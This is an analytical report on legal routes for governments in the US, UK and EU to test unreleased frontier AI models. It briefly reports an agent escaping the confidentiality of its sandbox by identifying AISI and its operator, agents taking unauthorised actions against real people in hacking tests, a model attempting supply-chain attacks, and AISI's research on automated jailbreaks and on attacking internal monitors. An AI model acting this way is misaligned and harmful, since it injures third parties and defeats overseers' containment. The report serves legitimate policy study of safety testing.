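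For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Judge Lin also barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but they can still end contracts lawfully. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's earlier, temporary order was also still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's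 *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the department could demand early testing in all its AI contracts, just as it demanded "any lawful use", and stop buying from companies that refuse. It would find it harder to designate such a company a supply chain risk, because the majority's reasoning depended on Anthropic's control over a product the department was using. A developer that withholds an unreleased model is not manipulating anything on the department's systems.

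Anthropic did not accept the term despite the pressure, and the government remained interested in its models. Anthropic gave government users access to Mythos, and by mid-April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun deploying it. This access rested on Anthropic's consent, even while the government was defending the designation in court.

### Models on the government's secure systems

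US law treats the most sensitive government computers as a separate category, called national security systems. Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines these as systems that an agency, or a contractor acting on its behalf, uses for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or other critical military tasks, along with systems that handle classified information. The definition excludes routine business such as payroll, so whether a model is part of a national security system could depend on whether it is helping to plan a strike or process expenses.

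The head of each agency is responsible for securing its national security systems and testing their defences. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets common rules, and the NSA's director oversees the security of these systems across the government. Executive Order 14409 gave the committee 30 days to make their cyber defence a priority. An agency can keep a model off a classified network until the model passes whatever tests the agency chooses.

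Officials also have more privacy in these settings than when they test a model on the developer's servers. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. An agency can therefore ask questions that would reveal secret plans or methods, and repeat a test knowing that the model has not changed.

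The definition of a national security system does not cover a developer's own research computers, even if the developer plans to sell the model to the government later. An agency can set conditions for a model that enters its network, but it must first buy the model or get the developer's consent.

### Why nuclear tests need the Energy Department

Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon have to take place on classified systems. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government declassifies it. The Energy Department controls this information, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

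If a model proposes a way to make a weapon smaller, only a tester with clearance would know whether it would work, and telling the developer "that's correct" could itself reveal a secret. Even the list of test questions might show which technical problems are the hardest. CAISI therefore has to rely on Energy Department specialists for this work.

The developer must first agree to put a copy of the model in a secure environment. Anthropic did so in 2024, when NNSA experts tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting. The results are secret, but the NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and Anthropic used it to build a filter for public products. The filter separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests. That is promising,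 but outsiders can't check how well the filter covers the most sensitive designs.

This testing also depends on the wider relationship between the company and the government. After Trump's order in February 2026, the NNSA issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause NNSA-funded projects that used the company's AI. It is not publicly known whether the pause affected tests of nuclear risks. Judge Lin ruled in August that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in cutting off Anthropic's products, but a court can't order a developer to submit its next model for voluntary testing.

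### What remains of the 2024 memorandum

President Biden tried to turn these separate efforts into a system with a national security memorandum in October 2024. It made the institute that is now CAISI the main government contact for developers who volunteered models for testing. The institute was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the Energy Department had the same deadline for tests of nuclear and radiological risks.

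Under the memorandum's nuclear instructions, the Energy Department was to build systems for both classified and unclassified tests, and to prepare the technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' private models into its facilities quickly and securely. But the memorandum did not require any company to send a model.

A month later the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce to coordinate tests across the government. Its founding members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The group lets a cyber specialist and a weapons scientist examine the same model without each agency negotiating separately with the developer.

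Trump's first-day order in January 2025 revoked Biden's main executive order on AI but did not name Biden's security memorandum on AI. It directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. Trump's own memorandum of June 2026 governs the security agencies' use of AI, so they would follow it wherever the two differ, whether or not Biden's is still formally in force.

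The taskforce outlasted the change of government, and CAISI still relies on it for expert help under its agreements of May 2026. The division of labour is also largely unchanged. The Energy Department runs the nuclear tests, and the NSA runs the classified cyber tests and now also the benchmark under Executive Order 14409. CAISI's position as the main contact is weaker because that order gives the leading roles to other agencies. The taskforce has no statute of its own and depends on developers to supply models.

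### Models a company keeps for itself

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the federal government's only attempt so far to require frontier developers in general to report on unreleased models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. Section 705 of the act lets the president require information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

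The order applied to anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order did not require developers to give officials the model, so officials who suspected a company of testing badly could not use the order to run their own tests.

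Commerce began requiring reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but never finalised it. The duty to report ended when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued because they did not depend on the order.

A president could try to use section 705 again, but most of the act, including that section, is set to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A bill described in the service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the act by five years. The act has lapsed and been restored before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, officials could rely on a clause in section 705 that continues the president's power for two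 years after the act ends, although a company could argue that the clause expired with the rest of the section.

Critics of Biden's order objected that he had used a law about industrial supply to regulate the safety of software. The government's best answer is that the armed forces now depend on frontier models, so the models' abilities and security are part of the country's industrial strength. That argument works well for questions about stolen weights or computing capacity, but is weaker for a general safety inspection of a consumer product. Section 705 also refers to inspecting a company's "premises or property". Officials might stretch that phrase to include watching a model run, but no court has ruled on this. The maximum penalties are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a large AI company, though its executives would take the risk of prison more seriously.

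Hegseth's threat against Anthropic involved a different part of the act, Title I, which lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers when national defence requires it. Under Commerce's regulations, a supplier can normally reject such an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Hegseth's department could have replied that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for military customers, so the terms were negotiable.

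An unreleased model would be harder to obtain this way. The law is poorly suited to the purpose because it puts government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and an unreleased model has no customers. The same regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A model still inside the laboratory fits that description well, unless officials treat it as a new version of a product already on sale. However, Commerce can override these grounds for refusal.

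Nuclear secrets may be an exception to this general weakness. Because Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, the government could argue that a model able to produce a real weapon design contains such data, even if nobody at the company had clearance. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No court has applied this argument to an AI model. It would at most help the government stop a release, and officials would first need to know what the model could do.

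### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act gives EU officials powers over commercial models but leaves defence to the member states. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The exclusion follows from the EU's founding treaties, under which national security is each member state's own responsibility.

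The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion for general-purpose models. If the French army builds a targeting system on a model that a company sells to the public, the targeting system is outside the act, but the company still has its ordinary duties for the public model. If the army later lent the system to the police for civilian work, the act would apply to that use. The act is less clear about a special version sold only to defence ministries. The exclusion refers to AI "systems", while the act regulates general-purpose "models" separately, so a developer and the EU's AI Office could disagree about who may examine that version.

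The exclusion removes EU control but gives defence ministries no new power to demand a model, so they have to rely on national law and their contracts. France, for example, has a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral AI for its armed forces, and can negotiate tests under it. A smaller country that buys an American model through a cloud provider has much less bargaining power.

British defence bodies are in a similar position. The Ministry of Defence can sign contracts and run trials under the government's general powers, and the Procurement Act 2023 governs most purchases. Under JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, staff must test systems before using them and keep checking them afterwards. Suppliers have to follow the rulebook only if their contracts require it. The Procurement Act also lets officials exclude a supplier that threatens national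 security, which is a milder counterpart to the American designation.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, works under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. The act lets GCHQ advise the government and others on protecting information, which is a reasonable basis for testing a model that a developer provides, but it does not require the developer to provide one. Ministers can impose secret notices on telecommunications companies under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, but Parliament wrote those powers mainly for surveillance, and using them to obtain an unreleased AI model would invite a legal challenge. They would also be difficult to enforce against a developer in California.

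## The United Kingdom: early access without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot make a company hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and only new legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Even so, on 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than three months later, news broke that the White House had asked two of those companies to delay Britain's access.

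### Why developers share models with Britain

Britain started early and spent more than anyone else. In 2023 the government gave AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, £100 million and promised AISI priority access to public supercomputers. Bloomberg still describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power, so a tester with its own budget can run tests that a poorer one would have to skip.

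The government spent much of the early money on people. By February 2024 the institute had recruited 23 researchers, as well as leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it wanted access to, according to progress reports listed by the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical talent to government despite paying less than the private sector. Hiring researchers who had worked inside AI laboratories probably did as much for access as any agreement, because they knew what to ask for and how valuable a finding would be to the company.

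Developers also benefit from working with AISI. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. Some of its work covers problems that a company would struggle to study alone. In February 2026, its researchers published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By July, they were attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own models. The institute also gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent testers use, including some in the United States.

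AISI's record on secure handling is more mixed. It uses code names and restricted staff lists for each test, and it has tried to break its own defences. In April 2026 it put an agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In early July AISI described using frontier models to search the same platform for configuration errors. Later that month, agents in its hacking tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. On 1 October AISI published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

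Developers could find the institute easier to trust because it reports its own failures, but the July incident also gives an argument to anyone who wants new models kept inside the United States. However, the companies' own security is not strong either. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

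The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have moved recently from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. AISI's own page still describes it as a research organisation within the science department, but the government's central website lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which also answered press questions about AISI in September 2026. AISI's page is therefore probably out of date. A move to the Cabinet Office would not give AISI any new power over companies.

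### What the companies have agreed to

AISI has a separate arrangement with each developer, and the public knows more about what these arrangements cover than about their terms. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one in July. Both deal mainly with using AI in public services and the economy, but they also cover cooperation with AISI on security. Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on joint research in December 2025.

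Microsoft's collaboration with AISI dates from 5 May 2026, the day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. AISI says the collaboration covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards, and researching how society can withstand the effects of AI. CAISI's agreement with Microsoft expressly covers testing before release, but AISI does not say in its short description of the collaboration when tests take place. No Microsoft model appears among the pre-release evaluations on AISI's blog.

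| Developer | Public arrangement with Britain | Known access before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Memorandum with the government, February 2025 | Several Claude models since 2024, including an early version of Opus 4.5; not Mythos 5.1 |
| OpenAI | Memorandum with the government, July 2025 | Several models since o1 in 2024, including GPT-6 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Research memorandum, December 2025 | Gemini 3 |
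| Microsoft | Collaboration announced May 2026 | No model named |
| xAI and Meta | None among AISI's announcements | Minister declined to say |

The last row comes from a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or receives, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said AISI tries to publish results where it can.

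Ministers have not applied that rule evenly. In July Narayan named three companies that were supplying models, and in September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both disclosures helped the government, one by defending the voluntary system and the other by softening the news that Anthropic had left AISI out. Confidentiality before a launch is defensible, since the existence of an unreleased model can be a trade secret. The case for refusing to confirm, months after a launch, whether a company took part is much weaker. Without that information, Parliament can't tell how much of the frontier the voluntary system covers.

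### The 2024 agreement with Washington

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research insights and access to models, and let expert staff move between them, according to the AI Safety Institute. The governments also planned at least one joint exercise on a model that was already public.

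An institute that received an unreleased model in confidence would normally need the developer's permission to pass it to the other institute. The agreement mentions "sharing model access", but the developers had not signed it. In the joint tests of late 2024, each institute ran its own experiments on the model. The agreement made it easier for the institutes to coordinate their tests and compare results, but each company still decided who received its models.

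The British and American institutes shared findings more freely. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the British institute had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with its American counterpart under the memorandum. Anthropic, an American company, did not sign an agreement with the US institute until August, so the US institute learned about the unreleased model from the British one.

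The agreement has little legal force. British governments use memoranda of understanding to record political intentions, and distinguish them from treaties, which bind under international law. Neither institute could sue the other for failing to share a result. The agreement is also between two technical bodies, and gives neither a say over what the White House asks of American companies.

The institutes have continued to cooperate under the Trump administration. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so access was not an issue. Joint work on an unreleased American model is more sensitive because an American official can object to Britain having the model at all.

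### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could have the model, and that it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Users had to go through one of two vetting schemes, one for defensive security work and one for the life sciences. Anthropic had developed the life sciences scheme with the US government.

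Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of its testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and that the risks from AI "do not stop at national borders". It pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested the week before. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking capability as "critical", so in early September Britain still had access to a model in the most dangerous class from OpenAI, though not from Anthropic.

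On 22 September President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the US had followed this policy "with every new frontier model".

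The companies and the White House have not published the request. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and on the unnamed American official, and a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, so there is little doubt that the request existed. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. The request's exact wording, its date and which models it covered are unknown. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects it to the three models launched on 22 September. If that is right, by the time the request was reported the British had already missed their chance to test those models before release. AISI could still use them as a customer would, with the safeguards switched on.

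Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan. AISI kept publishing on the other models it had access to. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The White House reportedly wanted Britain to test second, which is a milder demand than a ban. The order of testing still matters a great deal when the time before launch is short. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 November, and the American review ends on 25 October. AISI could run its automated tests in the remaining week, but there would be no time for experts to spend weeks attacking the safeguards, or for the developer to fix the weaknesses they found. AISI could therefore end up reporting on a model after its public release.

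The official reason for the request was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a good reason to delay access for companies that would use a powerful hacking tool daily, because each new user is another place from which it could leak. It is a weaker reason to delay access for a testing body that handles a model for a few weeks and reports faults to the developer. After the July incident, though, an American official could reasonably have worried about how AISI ran its tests.

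### Why Anthropic held the model back

Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The dates neither confirm this nor rule it out, because Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story, but the request may be older than the story. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

Anthropic has not explained the decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that the company has not linked it to AISI's findings about Mythos 5, the model responsible for most of the unauthorised actions in July. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the new model out of annoyance at bad publicity, though a company might do that. The launch announcement is more consistent with American pressure, because it tied wider access abroad to coordination with the US government.

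If US officials had been holding back "every new frontier model" from Britain, it is hard to explain why GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, reached AISI before its release. The Americans may have finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official made it sound.

### Whether Britain used to come first

AISI had started testing unreleased models by February 2024, six months before OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute. In June 2024, AISI received access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the US institute received the results second-hand. The public record for this early period does not support the official's implication that the United States had always received access first.

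After August 2024, it is unclear which government received models first. Both institutes tested the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and both the US government and AISI attacked the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. Neither the companies nor the governments publish when each tester received a model. Britain regularly had models before the public did, and at least once it had a model when its American counterpart apparently did not. No evidence has emerged that it routinely received them before the Americans in 2025 or 2026.

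### What authority the request had

None of the reports cites a law behind the request. Deccan Chronicle and the other outlets that followed Politico say the White House asked. Congress created ONCD to advise the president and coordinate cyber policy across the government, but gave it no power to order a private company to withhold a product from an ally.

Executive Order 14409 contains no rule against sharing a model with a foreign government. If the secret framework of August 2026 has such a rule, that rule binds a company only as far as the company agreed to it.

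The Commerce Department could have turned the request into a legal ban by sending an is-informed letter, as it had to Anthropic in June. No report mentions such a letter for this request, but both companies knew the department had used one only three months earlier. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration as dictating which companies could have new models. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful because Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the June controls.

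The request therefore seems to have had no legal force of its own, and Anthropic or OpenAI could lawfully have refused it. Refusing would still have carried considerable risk in September 2026.

### Whether access has resumed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' account of that story, American developers could again give Britain early access for safety testing without coming into conflict with the White House. According to Butcher's summary, the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan. Politico's account of the original request did not mention Google DeepMind. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

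Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report of 24 September and the Telegraph's of 11 October. If the request already applied when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted about six weeks.

The reversal removed an obstacle, and developers are probably permitted to share unreleased models with AISI again, but they still choose whether to do so, and it is not publicly known whether they have resumed. As of early December there was no public confirmation that AISI had received Mythos 5.1, and its blog lists no evaluation of an unreleased model after 11 October. This is only weak evidence that AISI lacks access, because ministers won't say which models it has and its reports usually follow a launch by some weeks.

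### The case for a statute

Putting testing on a "statutory footing" can mean two things. Parliament could establish AISI in law, with protected funding and independence from ministers, or it could require developers to submit models. Only a requirement to submit models would have helped in September.

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but the bill did not appear. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark made no commitment and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords a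 similar answer that October, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces.

That answer does not address the question. Regulators at the point of use, such as a hospital regulator checking how a doctor uses a diagnostic tool, cannot find out in advance whether a new model can break into the hospital's network.

In August 2026, after the incidents at AISI and Hugging Face, Narayan defended voluntary testing on the government's behalf but declined to rule out a statute, eWeek notes. In evidence to Parliament in July, he had said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. The September dispute weakened his defence because voluntary testing relied on access that the White House could interrupt with a request.

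Supporters of a statute can now cite that episode as well as earlier gaps in the voluntary system. The system covers only developers that choose to join, and in January ministers would not say whether xAI or Meta had. A developer under commercial pressure might also drop out just when its model becomes most worrying. A legal duty would apply to every developer, so a cautious company would not lose time to a rival that skipped the tests.

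The main argument against a statute is that it could make access worse. Developers have given AISI models without safeguards, records of known weaknesses and weekly meetings with their engineers, partly because AISI has no power to punish them. A company facing a legal duty would have its lawyers check each request, and might supply only what the law required. A statute could reduce this danger by keeping AISI separate from the regulator that enforces the duty, though companies would still wonder what its testers told the regulator.

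Parliament would also have to decide what must be tested. eWeek asks whether a duty would cover only the base model, or an agent with tools, passwords, network access and permission to act. The July incidents involved models with internet access and their developers' cyber filters switched off, so a test of the base model alone could have missed the behaviour. But a developer can't submit every combination of tools its customers might build, so a workable law would probably let the testers choose the set-up.

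Ministers have so far chosen narrower measures. Narayan was due to give a speech on 12 October saying that the companies must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, the legal changes planned for the speech were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. The government would learn of a dangerous model from such reports after someone had used it.

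In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much more drastic law. According to Jones, his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain, and ministers would have to track and limit systems that might lead to it. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and this one would have little effect on models being developed in California.

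Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should become less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of testing firms, set requirements for the evaluators that the government hires, and develop research on ways to verify what AI systems and agents are doing. They admit that helping to build the industry would take AISI beyond its present remit. The plan needs no cooperation from Washington and would keep AISI useful if developers shut it out again. But certified testing firms would, like AISI, still depend on developers to give them the models.

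### British law and an American model

Parliament can pass a law about conduct anywhere in the world, but enforcing it against a company in San Francisco is harder. The weights of an unreleased Anthropic or OpenAI model are probably on servers in the United States, where British officials have no power to enter a data centre and copy them.

Britain would therefore have to act on what the companies have or want in Britain. Most obviously, a law could forbid developers to offer a frontier model to British customers until AISI had tested it, which would give companies that wanted British sales a reason to cooperate. The law would not affect a model that its developer didn't plan to sell in Britain, such as Mythos 5.1 at launch. Developers could also release other models in America first and in Britain later. British users would then have to wait for a model that attackers could already be using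 against British networks.

Parliament could also impose legal duties on the companies' British offices. That would work best for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. The London subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic may have no authority over their parent companies' model weights, and a harsh penalty might persuade those companies to move their staff elsewhere.

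A dispute with Apple suggests how such a confrontation could go. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered the company to give it access to encrypted customer data. Apple withdrew its strongest encrypted storage option from British users instead of building a way in, and American officials pressed the British government to back down. Frontier developers could also withhold a product, and the White House has shown that it regards their models as American assets.

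The hardest case is a direct conflict of laws. If Britain required Anthropic to submit a model and the US Commerce Department required a licence to export it, the company could not obey both unless the department granted the licence. It would almost certainly follow American law, since its executives, computers and largest customers are in the United States.

A statute could still have made a difference in September 2026, because the White House had apparently only asked. A developer with a legal duty in Britain could have replied that it could not legally agree. US officials would then have had to drop the request or issue a formal order against a close ally, with the legal and diplomatic problems that would bring. They might well have issued the order. A British statute would give AISI little more than the voluntary system does if the US government is willing to do that.

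## The European Union and China: access required by law

The European Union and China both impose legal duties on AI developers, with or without their consent. The EU can learn about a powerful model before training starts, but its right to test the model probably begins only when the model reaches the European market. China's internet regulator usually learns about a model later, when the developer wants to open a public service. The regulator can then test the finished model by asking it questions, and can keep the service closed until it is satisfied with the model.

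### What developers owe the EU before launch

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. The dangers include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office.

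A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Developers usually know in advance that a model will meet the threshold. According to the lawmakers' explanation, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, they plan training well ahead and allocate the computing power up front. If a company decides on 10 January to spend 3 × 10^25 operations on a model and starts training in March, its notice is due by 24 January, possibly a year before launch.

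The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but the developer doesn't have to send the model. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the developer doesn't send a notice, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 of the act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The act's recitals, which explain its purpose, say the developer should evaluate the model, especially before its first launch. But the act does not set aside time for the government to repeat the developer's tests.

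Most leading developers follow a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the mandatory duties behind it.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework for managing risk within four weeks of notifying the Commission, then gives the AI Office a copy. The developer runs lighter evaluations at points chosen in advance during development, and a full assessment before launch. It records the results in a "model report", where it also explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have this report by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting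 in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. An outside firm may therefore test a model before launch, while the AI Office receives only paperwork. Neither the act nor the code requires the developer to wait for the office's approval.

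### The Commission's power to open up a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by requesting documents. *Article 91* allows it to request the technical records that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply.

If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* text. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

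The act describes access only as being through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the connection through which software sends queries to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is much more specific, listing the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

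The regulation also addresses practical obstacles that weaken voluntary tests. The Commission can make a developer switch off logging, something Britain's AI Security Institute has to negotiate for. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which long tests of agents need. On paper, this is deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have given any government voluntarily.

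The Commission may find it harder to recruit independent testers than to get access. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model have recently been paid by a frontier developer. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission will often have to choose between more experienced testers and more independent ones.

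Under the European Commission's *Article 93* text, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled, without meeting that condition, although the measure must still be necessary and appropriate.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company can be fined for refusing access to a model even if the model turns out to be safe.

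The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package that postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The official text as of 27 July shows no amendment to Articles 91, 92 or 93.

### Whether these powers reach an unreleased model

The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A separate article excludes research, testing and development from the act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from these two provisions that the act covers only models on the EU market. If that is right, the AI Office can't demand access to a model that is still in development, even if it looks dangerous.

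The Commission reads the act more broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The rules on notification and evaluation support this view, because there would be little point in requiring a model to be reported during planning, or evaluated before its first release, if the law did not apply to it until launch.

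The two readings are partly compatible. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe has to prepare for the launch properly, and the Commission can check afterwards whether it did. On this view, a company that skips its evaluations is in breach on the day of the launch, so it has a strong reason to do them early. But that doesn't give the AI Office a right to use the model before the launch. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

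The July regulation may give the Commission a way to act sooner. Article 5(3) allows urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the act. If a company announced a launch for next week and a whistleblower showed that it had run no safety tests, the Commission could try to stop the launch. The company would reply that it had not yet broken any rule, and that a regulation filling in the details of the AI Act can't extend the act's reach. No court has ruled on these arguments.

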